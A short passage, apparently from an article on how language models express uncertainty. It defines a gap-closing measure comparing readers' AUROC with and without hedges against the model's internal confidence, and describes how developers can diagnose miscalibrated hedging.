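(AUROC of readers with hedges − AUROC of readers without) / (AUROC of internal confidence − AUROC of readers without)

Readers might score 0.59 without hedges and the model's confidence might score 0.75, figures similar to those of Steyvers and colleagues. Hedges that raised readers' score to 0.67 would close half the gap.

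A developer can use the pattern of failures to decide what to fix. If ratings of how sure the model sounds don't match its internal confidence, either the model places its hedges badly or readers misunderstand them, and the developer can use the faithfulness scores to find out which. If the ratings do match but people still accept wrong answers, the model is probably confident in its mistakes, and better hedging won't help until its confidence is more accurate. If people spot the doubtful answers and still get them wrong, they need a source to check.
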